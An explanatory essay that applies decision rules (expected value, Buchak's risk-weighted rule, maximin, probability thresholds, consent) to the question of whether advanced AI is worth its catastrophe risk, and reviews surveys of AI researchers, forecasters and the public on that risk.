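In Bostrom's surgery analogy, the patient decides for himself. Haggstrom complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, and argues that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also thinks Bostrom ignores most of what people want. If you asked ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, he expects they would call the question mad rather than answer 95% or even 1%.

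Bostrom answered a similar complaint from a commenter by saying that one can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but an average gain in life expectancy doesn't give anyone permission to impose the risk of a launch on eight billion people, including those who had refused it.

Another commenter applied the argument to earlier generations. If people in the Middle Ages had been offered a gamble with a 4% chance of living 1,400 years and a 96% chance of extinction, Bostrom's simplest model would have favored taking it. There would then have been a 96% chance that nobody alive today was ever born. Another reader defended Bostrom's focus on existing people, citing falling birth rates as evidence that most people seem to care mainly about those already living.

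Counting future people has a clearer effect on the case for delaying AI than on whether AI is good overall. Whether it makes AI look better or worse depends on how much AI would do for them, which nobody knows. But the delay formula uses only the sum of the gain and the loss, and the value of a long future increases that sum whether it is part of the gain or the loss. A few years' delay deprives later generations of very little by comparison, so anyone who gives them much weight should be willing to wait a long time for even a small reduction in risk.

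### A risk that nobody knows

The models assume the decision maker knows the risk. An average of the possible risks is enough to choose between launching now and never launching. When waiting is an option, the spread of those risks also matters, because people may learn the true risk while they wait.

Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 25%, an average of 13%. That is almost exactly the break-even risk in the one-step example with a curvature of 2, so launching now is worth next to nothing. If a perfect test could show which figure was correct, people would launch at 1% and cancel at 25%, and the expected value would be 0.42, nearly half the value of certain success. Waiting for the test would be worthwhile even if the delay lost half the gain.

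Real tests will be worse than that. Bostrom models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. Such tests improve expected outcomes in his model by less than 4%. He adds that even a good test helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

### Rivals and botched pauses

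In Jones's models, as in Growiec and Prettner's, a single planner who wants what is best for everyone makes the decision. But Growiec and Prettner expect that in reality a few political leaders or company heads will make it, and they think such people's careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for risk. Competition could also push these leaders into a gamble they would prefer to avoid.

Delay can make things worse if a less careful competitor launches first. If a company with a 10% risk waits and a competitor with a 20% risk launches instead, p′ is higher than p. Bostrom thinks the least troublesome pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead to do safety work, because that pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he says it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead amounts to a few months.

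Government pauses could last longer and go wrong in more ways. Bostrom worries that AI work would move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programs. He also worries that chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause, so AI would advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. And he fears that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban.

The formula can help to weigh that last fear. In the earlier example with a gain of 100 and a loss of 500, launching now at a 10% risk was worth 40. If a pause cut the risk to 2% and had no other drawback, launching afterwards would be worth 88. A permanent ban would be worth zero, so pausing would remain the better choice unless the chance of the pause becoming permanent was above about 55%. Someone who expected the pause to cut the risk only to 8% would value the later launch at 52, and a chance of about 23% that the ban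 became permanent would cancel the benefit of pausing.

### Unequal gains

These models assume that everyone gains equally from growth, but extinction would also kill people who had gained nothing. In the earlier example of a tenfold increase in consumption with a curvature of 2, the acceptable risk was 13%. If half the population gained nothing and the other half became 19 times as rich, average consumption would still rise tenfold, but the acceptable risk would fall to 7%. If 1% of the population took the entire gain, it would fall to about 0.2%. A forecast of enormous average growth therefore can't justify much risk unless there is some reason to expect that most people will benefit.

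Jones also points out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble because extra consumption is worth more to them. In the same example, someone with half the average American consumption should accept a risk of up to 26% for a tenfold increase, while someone with twice the average should accept only 6.5%. By this reasoning, company heads, who are much richer than that, should be among the most cautious people in the world about gambling for more consumption. Their willingness to go ahead suggests that they want something else from AI, expect a lower risk, or don't reason this way.

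Age matters more than wealth in Bostrom's model. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, someone with ten years left to live should want to launch once the risk falls to 48%, but someone with 60 years left should want to wait until it falls to 13%. Starting from a risk of 50%, the older person would wait about four months and the younger one nearly 13 years. Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would move the best date earlier, since the old and the sick have the least time to wait. A young person who expects 60 more healthy years could accept every number in his model and still object to being put at risk that early.

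## Rules other than expected value

Suppose AI carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, and the loss would be ten times the gain. If the gain counts as 1, the expected value is +0.45, so AI is good by this rule. It would remain good at any chance of catastrophe below 9.1%. Someone could accept all these numbers and still deny that AI is good for society, because she doesn't think expected value should decide the question. She might think that bad outcomes deserve more weight than their probability gives them, or that nobody has the right to take this gamble on behalf of eight billion other people.

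### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The second reserve has the higher expected value, by 50 to 49, but the first seems a perfectly sensible choice because she dislikes the risk of a wasted trip. The curvature in Jones's models can't explain this choice, since the hundredth bird is worth as much to Sheila as the first.

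The philosopher Lara Buchak defends choices like Sheila's in her book *Risk and Rationality*. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, keeps the values and probabilities and adds a person's attitude to risk. The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome, since the person is certain to do at least that well. It then adds the improvement each better outcome would bring over the one below it, multiplied by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious person might use the square of that chance, so a 50% chance counts as 25%.

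For AI, the worst outcome is −L. The only improvement is from catastrophe to success, which is worth G + L and has probability 1 − p, so

risk-weighted value = −L + (1 − p)²(G + L)

Without the square, this is ordinary expected value. Setting it to zero gives

break-even p = 1 − √(L/(G + L))

If the loss is ten times the gain, L/(G + L) is 10/11, or 0.909. Its square root is 0.953, so the break-even risk falls from 9.1% to 4.7%. At a risk of 5%, the risk-weighted value is −10 + 0.9025 × 11, or −0.07, so AI is bad under this rule but good under expected value.

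Squaring roughly halves any small break-even, so it can change the verdict only for people whose p is within a factor of about two of their break-even. Marta, Joel, Ruth and Owen would all keep their verdicts. Ruth comes closest to changing hers, because her break-even drops from 20% to 10.6% and her p is 10%. Squaring is also very cautious. Sheila would swap her 50% chance of 100 species for a guaranteed 26. With an exponent of 1.5, which Pettigrew calls moderate, she would need about 35 to make the swap. The break-even for AI would then be 6.2%, and the 5% gamble would still be good.

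Applying Buchak's rule can easily count the same caution twice. Suppose Joel derives his ratio of loss to gain from being indifferent at a 5% risk of catastrophe. The ratio is 19 under expected value and 9.3 under Buchak's rule with squared probabilities, but his break-even risk is 5% either way. Buchak's rule can change his verdict only if he judged the badness of a catastrophe in some other way, such as by counting years of life.

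Critics object that the rule lets irrelevant facts affect decisions. Imagine a coin toss unrelated to AI. On heads, humanity safely gets everything AI would have brought, whether or not anyone builds it. On tails, the choice about AI is the same as before. Building AI makes a difference only on tails, so it seems the coin shouldn't affect the decision. But with squared chances, building AI is now worth 0.46 and refusing it 0.25, so taking the 5% gamble has become the better choice. A defender of Buchak can reply that the coin matters to anyone who judges the gamble as a whole, because it cuts the total chance of catastrophe to 2.5%. This reply assumes that a rational person may care about the overall spread of outcomes, which is what the two sides disagree about.

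All this assumes that catastrophe is the worst possible outcome. Pettigrew considers a future worse than extinction, in which humanity survives for a billion years and most people live in unremitting pain. He gives this future a 1 in 10 million chance and an equally long happy future a 1 in 100,000 chance. Expected value strongly favors preventing extinction. With an exponent of 1.5, however, the weight on the happy future shrinks to 1 in 32 million, while the weight on the miserable one grows to 1 in 6.7 million. The miserable future counts for almost five times as much, and under the rule, a peaceful end to humanity ranks above an effort to prevent extinction.

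Most people would take this as a reason to distrust one of the assumptions. In the published version, Pettigrew presents it as a challenge to longtermism (the view that the most urgent priorities concern the distant future), not as an argument for hastening extinction. A reply, *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, argues that even very cautious people might do better to work on making a miserable future less likely. Pettigrew's calculations partly support this. If the effort to prevent extinction also improves the odds of a good future, someone with an exponent of 1.5 soon comes to prefer that effort, although a more cautious person may not.

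Caution therefore doesn't always count against AI. Someone whose worst case is a permanent, brutal tyranny has to ask whether AI makes that more likely, by giving rulers better tools of control, or less likely, by helping people resist. Her answer could matter more to her verdict than her estimate of extinction risk.

### Choosing by the worst case

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Unlike Buchak's rule, it doesn't require a probability. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) asks when a regulator could reasonably follow it. He doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years.

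The case for maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule plausible when three conditions all hold. The chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the risky one. Stephen Gardiner, who applies maximin to environmental policy, adds that the threat must be realistic. In his example, a person who takes the first option either gets $100 or is shot, and a person who takes the second gets either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds should take the second, because the chance of an extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot.

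If AI might cause extinction and the alternative is a world that carries on much as now, a person following maximin would reject AI however large the gain. Economists have objected that only an infinitely risk-averse person would choose this way. Sunstein disagrees because the objection relies on probabilities that the chooser, by assumption, doesn't have. But he accepts a version of it when the probability lies within a known range. If regulators knew that the risk was between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin would still require them to eliminate it at any cost. A person who can say that p is between 1% and 25% is in a similar position, and can use the break-even formula instead of maximin.

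Rawls's second condition, that the people choosing care little about what they could gain, is harder to meet. Most people who follow AI do care about what it could bring, and Sunstein writes that eliminating its worst cases would also lose "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". In 1983 the philosopher Jon Elster recommended judging nuclear power by its worst case, on the assumption that the alternatives had equally good best cases. Sunstein admires the analysis but says the example now looks badly out of date.

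Humanity could also die out without AI, in a nuclear war or an engineered plague that AI might have prevented. Maximin, which ranks options by their worst possible outcomes, then ranks developing AI and giving it up equally. Although the rule is meant to be cautious, it also ranks careful and reckless AI development equally if either could end in extinction, even if the risk is 0.1% with careful development and 50% with reckless development.

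Sunstein treats maximin as a rule of thumb. Before applying it, he would ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. Both questions concern the size of the outcomes, so a regulator may be able to answer them without any probabilities. These considerations favour slowing AI over banning it, because people would lose some of the gain from AI if it were delayed by a few years but all of it under a permanent ban, including what Sunstein calls possible "miracles".

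Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it would probably reduce well-being. A society that spent everything on eliminating one uncertain catastrophe might have nothing left for dangers that are merely terrible but have a 90% chance of happening. Yet his later paper ends by endorsing strong protective measures against genuine catastrophes of unknown probability, including those from AI, when it would be unwise to wait and learn more. He accepts that people may take too many precautions as a result.

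The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that gives some weight, w, to the worst case and the rest to the best. AI is then good when (1 − w)G is greater than wL, which is the break-even formula with w in place of p. A person who thinks the loss is ten times the gain has to decide whether the weight she gives the worst case, rather than its probability, is above 9.1%.

### Ignoring very small chances

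Expected value can also give too much weight to remote possibilities. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* describes a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises to use magic to give you an enormous number of happy days in return for your wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but he can promise enough days to make the expected value of paying him positive.

In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) uses "fanaticism" for the view that for every good outcome, some tiny chance of an even greater good would be better, and that for every disaster, some tiny chance of an even greater disaster would be worse. On the largest estimates of humanity's future, the break-even probability of catastrophe for AI was 1 in 31 million, and counting digital minds could make it far lower. A fanatic might then have to call AI bad even if the chance of catastrophe were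 one in a trillion.

The obvious remedy is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, because that is roughly a healthy 56-year-old's chance of dying within a day, and hardly anyone worries about that. This threshold can change a verdict on AI only if p is below 0.01% and the loss is more than about 10,000 times the gain. It would not change the verdict for Owen, who puts p at 1% and the loss at a thousand times the gain.

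Most published estimates are far above Buffon's threshold of 0.01%. Growiec and Prettner report that forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus attribute about three percentage points of extinction risk by 2100 to AI, and that the philosopher Toby Ord attributes about ten. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is 38 times the threshold. Exceptions include Yann LeCun, whose view Growiec and Prettner represent with a figure below 0.01%, and the members of the public who said 1 in 30 million when asked for odds. So a person who dismisses all concern about AI catastrophe as a Pascal's mugging is disputing the probability, not the rule for using it.

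A small chance of a very long future can still raise the stakes for a person who ignores very small chances. Suppose that p is 1%, and that humanity has a 0.5% chance of lasting the full 500 million years if AI doesn't end it. The chance that AI deprives humanity of that long future is 1% of 0.5%, or 1 in 20,000, which is small enough to ignore. If she ignores it, her break-even could be as high as the 3.8% of Thorstad's smaller future, and AI is good because p is lower than that. But she might look instead at the chance of having the long future at all, which is 1 in 200 and too large to ignore. The long future then counts in full, the break-even can be as low as 1 in 160,000, and AI is bad.

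A risk can also be divided by time. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year, so someone who considered each year separately could ignore the risk every year. A defender of the threshold can reply that people should apply it to the whole risk of a course of action. That is sensible, but people can disagree about where a course of action begins and ends.

Kosonen (2022) adds in her dissertation that someone who ignores small probabilities may be open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave them certain to be worse off. She regards one such money pump as a particularly hard problem for the view that small probabilities should be ignored. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) also denies that ignoring them would defeat the case for giving priority to the distant future. A probability threshold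 may therefore fail to remove Owen's enormous stakes.

Every alternative has its own drawback. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years, then for one with a slightly lower chance of giving a hundred years, and so on. Each swap looks worthwhile. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket would give an unimaginably long life if it worked, but it will almost certainly fail and its owner will die that night.

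Beckstead and Thomas call a person who accepts every swap reckless. If she refuses one, she is timid, because she turns down a vastly larger prize to avoid a tiny extra risk. Her only other choice is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is no better than the first. She then has to reject transitivity, the principle that an option which beats a second one also beats everything the second one beats. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* also discusses Hayden Wilkinson's argument that if people reject fanaticism, their choices today can depend on how well life went in ancient India, which they can't affect. This resembles the complaint about Buchak's rule and the coin.

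The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) argues that nobody has to solve the paradox, because people managed without formal decision theory for nearly all of history and can set it aside when enormous values make it give absurd answers. For AI, that would be a reason to distrust a verdict based on 5 billion billion years of future life, but not one based on a 5% risk and a loss ten times the gain.

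### Risks that people have not agreed to

A company that launches a dangerous AI system would put people at risk without asking them. Many people think it is wrong to expose others to a serious risk of death without their agreement, even if those others would gain on average. Haggstrom's demand for the agreement of most of the world's population is one version of this view. Someone who holds this view could still think that AI would be good for society.

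Taken literally, a rule against imposing risk would forbid nearly everything. Every driver exposes pedestrians to some risk of death without asking them. Refusing to build AI also leaves people, without their consent, to die of diseases it might have cured. Defenders of the rule can reply that each driver adds only a small risk, that most people benefit from roads, and that voters have some say over speed limits. They can add that killing someone is worse than failing to save them, which many people believe but those who judge actions only by their consequences reject.

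A less strict rule would give extra weight to the people who are most afraid of the risk. Pettigrew imagines the leader of eight roped climbers on a dangerous mountain, who has to decide whether to go on before she can consult the others. All eight agree on the odds and on how bad an injury would be, but three would turn back and five would continue. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. Buchak goes further and says that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as if they had the most cautious reasonable attitude. Pettigrew finds this too strong, because it would let one very cautious citizen veto nuclear power. He thinks a government may build nuclear plants if the vast majority believe that the benefits outweigh the dangers.

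It therefore matters how much risk the public would accept from AI. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. Noetel compares this with forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100, and likens the danger from AI to five Dreamliners crashing every day.

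Five crashes a day is an average over many futures in which AI causes no catastrophe and a few in which it kills an enormous number of people. The risk to one person is easier to compare. In the tournament question with medians of 2% and 12%, a catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity. A 2% chance of that gives each person at least a 0.2% risk of death. A 0.2% risk is the same as that of taking 60,000 flights, or one a day for 164 years.

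The comparison with nuclear power is less unfavourable to AI. A 0.2% risk spread over 75 years is about 1 in 37,500 a year, which lies between the two British limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Joel's 10% would be 1 in 750 a year if everyone died, far above the upper limit. Even at 0.2%, the comparison may be too favourable to AI, because after a nuclear accident the rest of the world would still be there to help the survivors.

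About half of the Australians also said that they wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. If they were judging by expected value, they think the loss is more than 99 times the gain. Bostrom's break-even risk for 20 extra years was 33%, so they may have been counting more than their own lives. Or they may have refused on principle, in which case no ratio describes their view.

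Many of these respondents might also have refused at 0.01%, since they lose nothing by answering an abstract question cautiously and people handle small percentages badly. Their views on delay are easier to reconcile with expected value. Four in five would support delaying advanced AI for ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. If the delay gave up a quarter of the gain from AI, it would still be worthwhile for anyone who thinks the loss from a catastrophe is more than about 4.5 times the full gain. A majority also supported delays of 50 years, which many of them wouldn't outlive.

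If the answers are sincere, the cautious Australians are a much larger group than one nervous citizen with a veto. Their share of the respondents is larger than the three climbers' share of the eight, and the risk they object to is lower than most published estimates. Pettigrew's principle implies that a government choosing for all the Australians should be more cautious than expected value requires. But the other half didn't refuse the 1% risk, and they would have to go without any benefits AI might have brought them.

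### One gamble under each rule

The table uses the earlier gamble, with a 5% chance of catastrophe and a loss ten times the gain, and assumes a safe baseline.

| Rule | Result at p = 5% | Verdict | Highest acceptable p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | +0.45 | Good | 9.1% |
| Risk-weighted, with squared chances | −0.07 | Bad | 4.7% |
| Maximin | Worst case of −10, against 0 | Bad | Zero |
| Ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000 | +0.45, because 5% is too large to ignore | Good | 9.1% |
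| Consent | No sum decides it | Wrong to impose without agreement | Whatever those at risk would accept |

If safety research cut the risk to 2%, the risk-weighted value would rise to +0.56, so AI would also count as good under that rule. It would still not count as good under maximin, and the Australians who refused a 1% risk would still reject it. To win their agreement, a developer would have to reduce the risk much further or offer them something they valued more than 20 extra years of life.

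## How AI researchers and forecasters combine optimism with a serious risk

Most AI researchers expect advanced AI to turn out well, but most also put the risk of catastrophe above 1%. About half of the Australians in Noetel's survey would not accept a 1% risk.

The fullest evidence of how much hope and fear one person can hold at once comes from AI Impacts' question about the five possible long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues collected the answers in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and their peer-reviewed paper came out two years later. The data are now three years old, and ChatGPT had been available for less than a year when they were collected. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In *FAQ*, a defense of the survey's methods, Grace (2025) promised the new results soon,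 but they don't seem to have appeared.

### Optimists who see a real chance of disaster

Of the 2023 respondents, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Grace and colleagues call these people net optimists. But 48% of them also gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. About a third of all respondents (48% of 68%) therefore held both views.

In all, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and most of these respondents were net optimists (about 33 of the 58 percentage points). The pessimists also had mixed expectations, with 59% giving extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

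The median probability of extremely bad outcomes was 5%, and the mean was 9%. The mean is higher because 38% of respondents gave 10% or more, some much more. The mean is the appropriate estimate for a reader who trusts every respondent equally. At 9%, AI counts as good if the loss from an extremely bad outcome is less than about 10 times the gain otherwise.

Asking about extinction directly produced a higher average. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the 1,321 AI Impacts respondents who estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median was still 5%. The same respondents had also answered the five-outcome question, and anyone who regards such disempowerment as extremely bad should have given the "extremely bad" outcome at least as high a probability. Perhaps they gave the worst outcome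 less when they had to divide the probability among five outcomes. At 16.2%, AI counts as good only if the loss is less than about five times the gain.

Another group of respondents estimated the chance of the same outcome from loss of control alone. Their median estimate was 10%, higher than the figure for all causes together. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

### Why "probably good" can still be bad on balance

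A net optimist thinks good outcomes are more likely than bad ones, but that comparison leaves out how good or bad the outcomes would be. A bet with a 90% chance of winning $100 and a 10% chance of losing $5,000 will probably win, but on average it loses $410. Hana, the invented researcher, gave good outcomes a 55% chance and bad ones 25%, so she is a net optimist. She should still call HLMI bad if she thinks the worst outcome is more than 2.8 times as bad as the best is good.

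The survey's medians suggest an even lower limit. In 2023 the median probability was 10% for extremely good outcomes and 5% for extremely bad ones. If one person gave both answers and the milder outcomes canceled out, she should call HLMI good only if the worst outcome is less than twice as bad as the best is good. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, the medians were 20% and 5%, so the limit would have been four times. A researcher whose views moved with the medians could have gone from calling HLMI good to calling it bad because she thought extremely good outcomes had become less likely, even if she was no more afraid of extinction.

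For a typical optimist, though, the milder outcomes probably add some value. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked 524 researchers a very similar question, and Grace and colleagues report the medians for all five outcomes. The last column of the table uses Hana's values of +100 for the best outcome, +20 for the milder good one and −20 for the milder bad one.

| Outcome | Median probability, 2019 | Contribution |
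|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | +20 |
| On balance good | 27% | +5.4 |
| More or less neutral | 16% | 0 |
| On balance bad | 10% | −2 |
| Extremely bad | 2% | ? |

The medians add up to only 75% because the middle answer for each outcome can come from a different person. Someone whose own estimates matched these medians should call HLMI good unless she thought the worst outcome was more than about 12 times as bad as the best was good. Changing only the last row, to the 2023 survey's 5%, lowers that limit to about five times. Neither survey included a question about how bad extinction would be, so nobody can tell from the answers how many net optimists would call HLMI good on balance.

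### Faster or slower

Researchers came to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner without becoming more worried. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047, while the mean probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%.

Respondents also disagreed about whether AI should slow down. When Grace and colleagues asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". Slightly more people preferred faster progress (39%) than slower progress (35%). Those who chose "much slower" could make up at most about an eighth of the people who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance.

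A researcher can fear disaster without wanting AI development to slow down, because they may doubt that the world would use the extra time well. About 70% of respondents thought society should give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, which someone can support whatever pace of development they prefer.

Opinion may have moved toward caution since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. That is well above the 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023, but the questions differ. Someone could want the leading companies to slow down and still want faster progress on AI that reads medical scans.

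Many people inside those companies also combine hope with fear. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, write that AI could help to create "a dramatically better future", but they also see "a real risk" that AI's abilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow AI development deliberately, but they don't ask for a slowdown now. This position suits people who think AI is probably worth having but expect to learn more about the danger. Signing was voluntary, so the number of signatories doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree.

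### Does the AI Impacts survey exaggerate the fear?

Some researchers think the survey's questions encourage alarming answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that some of them told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher expects. He thought almost any result could then support alarming conclusions.

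He has a point about headlines announcing a 5% chance of extinction, since anyone who thinks HLMI has only an even chance of arriving should halve that figure. But they should also halve the chance of enjoying HLMI's benefits. If the world stays at its baseline without HLMI, assuming that HLMI arrives doubles both the expected gain and the expected loss, so the assumption can't make a good expected outcome look bad. Grace and colleagues also asked about extinction directly, without that assumption, and the median answers were 5% or 10%.

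Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, complained to Scientific American that the questions didn't specify how AI would drive humanity extinct. Respondents had to imagine the scenario themselves, so two people who both answered 5% may have had very different disasters in mind. Grace concedes that it isn't entirely clear which extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined, and that some mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments. This leaves both the probability and the size of the loss unclear, since humanity could recover from some disasters.

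O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for forecasts treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. This is a fair criticism of quoting a single median, but less fair to the five-outcome question, which lets each respondent express uncertainty and shows how widely the answers vary. Questions that don't ask for a number can also reveal serious concern. In a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguistics researchers, which Grace and colleagues cite, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

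Grace replies that people can't avoid guessing, because a decision to rush or regulate a technology depends on guesses about its benefits and harms. She adds that the survey disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Neither argument shows that the 5% is accurate, and she says the figures are only rough estimates.

She also doubts that people say 5% when they mean something tiny, because someone who meant 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would naturally type 0 or 1. This is a persuasive argument against rounding as the explanation, but researchers might still have given lower answers after reading a list of rare events, as the college graduates did in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment.

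Another possible source of bias is that people who fear AI may be keener to answer questions about it. This effect can be large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5% beforehand, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers asked nearly the same question. AI Impacts tried to avoid this bias by writing to about 20,000 researchers, describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and paying participants. About 15% responded. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, so people already preoccupied with the risk can't account for that median. The 85% who didn't respond could still differ in other ways.

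### What researchers worry about most

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed researchers in June and July 2024 and analyzed answers from 4,260 of them. Only 9% said that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, while 87% thought that the benefits were greater or that the two were balanced. In a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics, 28% of the British public said the risks were greater. The 9% is probably the best estimate in these surveys of the share of researchers who think AI is bad for society. Because the 87% includes everyone who saw an even balance, it doesn't show how many think AI is good.

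Grace considers this survey weaker than her own, partly because she puts its response rate at 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%. Their rate includes all 7,595 people who started the survey, out of 99,516 emailed, while Grace's includes only the 4,260 in the final analysis.

The UCL team also asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written answers by topic. Malicious use accounted for 11%, misuse for 10%, misinformation for 9% and jobs for 7%. Only 3% named existential risk. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents the answers as insight into how researchers see the risks now, not as predictions.

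A researcher can name misinformation as her main worry because she sees it every day, and still put the chance of extinction at 5%. The 3% also leaves out some people who may have been thinking of a catastrophe. The team counted another 4% under "alignment and control", and presumably put fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus under malicious use.

The 3% figure is surprisingly low if half of all researchers see at least a 5% chance of something like extinction. Anyone who ranked worries by expected loss would find it hard to put misinformation above that. Many researchers may have little confidence in their 5% and have given a number only because somebody asked for one. Others may believe it but find the danger too remote or abstract to worry about. In either case, a researcher's stated p may affect her overall judgement of AI less than it would under the break-even formula.

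### Agreement on harms, disagreement on benefits

AI researchers and the British public seem to differ far more over AI's benefits than over its harms. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to choose AI's negative effects from a list, the top three were the same as the public's: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But fewer than 1% of researchers said they didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later than the public, though those based in the UK gave broadly similar answers to the rest.

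Bao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and compared them with the public. They used a statistical method that groups people who answered similarly. O'Donovan and colleagues report the results.

| Group | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
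| Skeptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists saw both high risks and high benefits. If the positive group saw high benefits and low risks, and the skeptical group the opposite, the table also shows that scientists and the public differed mainly on benefits. About 62% of scientists saw high benefits, compared with 26% of the public, while about 50% of scientists and 47% of the public saw high risks.

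In the break-even formula, the scientists seem to have a larger G than the public, which could lead them to a more favorable verdict even with the same fear of catastrophe. But "high risks" can mean lost jobs or false information as easily as extinction, so the 40.9% doesn't measure how many scientists have a high p.

### The forecasters in 2026

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its expert panel, LEAP, about AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years. Among AI experts, 57.5% predicted a somewhat or very positive impact, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public.

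Superforecasters' lower estimates of extinction risk might help to explain why they were more positive about AI than the experts. At the AI experts' median estimate of 3% in the institute's 2022 tournament, AI counts as good if the loss is less than about 32 times the gain. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the limit is about 262 times. The difference between these estimates would therefore change the verdict only for people who put the loss at between 32 and 262 times the gain. There may be many such people, especially among those who count future generations.

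But the two groups also disagree about more ordinary harms. Among the panel's experts, 68.4% thought AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 50.9% of its superforecasters. That concern could lower the experts' overall verdict even if they weren't thinking about extinction.

The experts' answers also show that people can be optimistic about AI while expecting harm from it, not just fearing it. Overall impact was predicted to be positive by 57.5% of them, and 68.4% expected relationships to suffer. If the same experts answered both questions, at least a quarter of them predicted both.

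Panelists also came to expect a larger impact from AI. They rated how important it would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is agriculture, and level 10 is the rise of humans. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. In the 2026 survey, experts gave level 10 an average probability of 11%.

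A higher rating doesn't necessarily mean a better future, because the scale measures how important AI's effects are, not whether they are good. AI that cured most diseases and AI that killed everyone could both reach level 10. If a forecaster doubles her estimates of both the gain and the loss, her break-even point stays the same.

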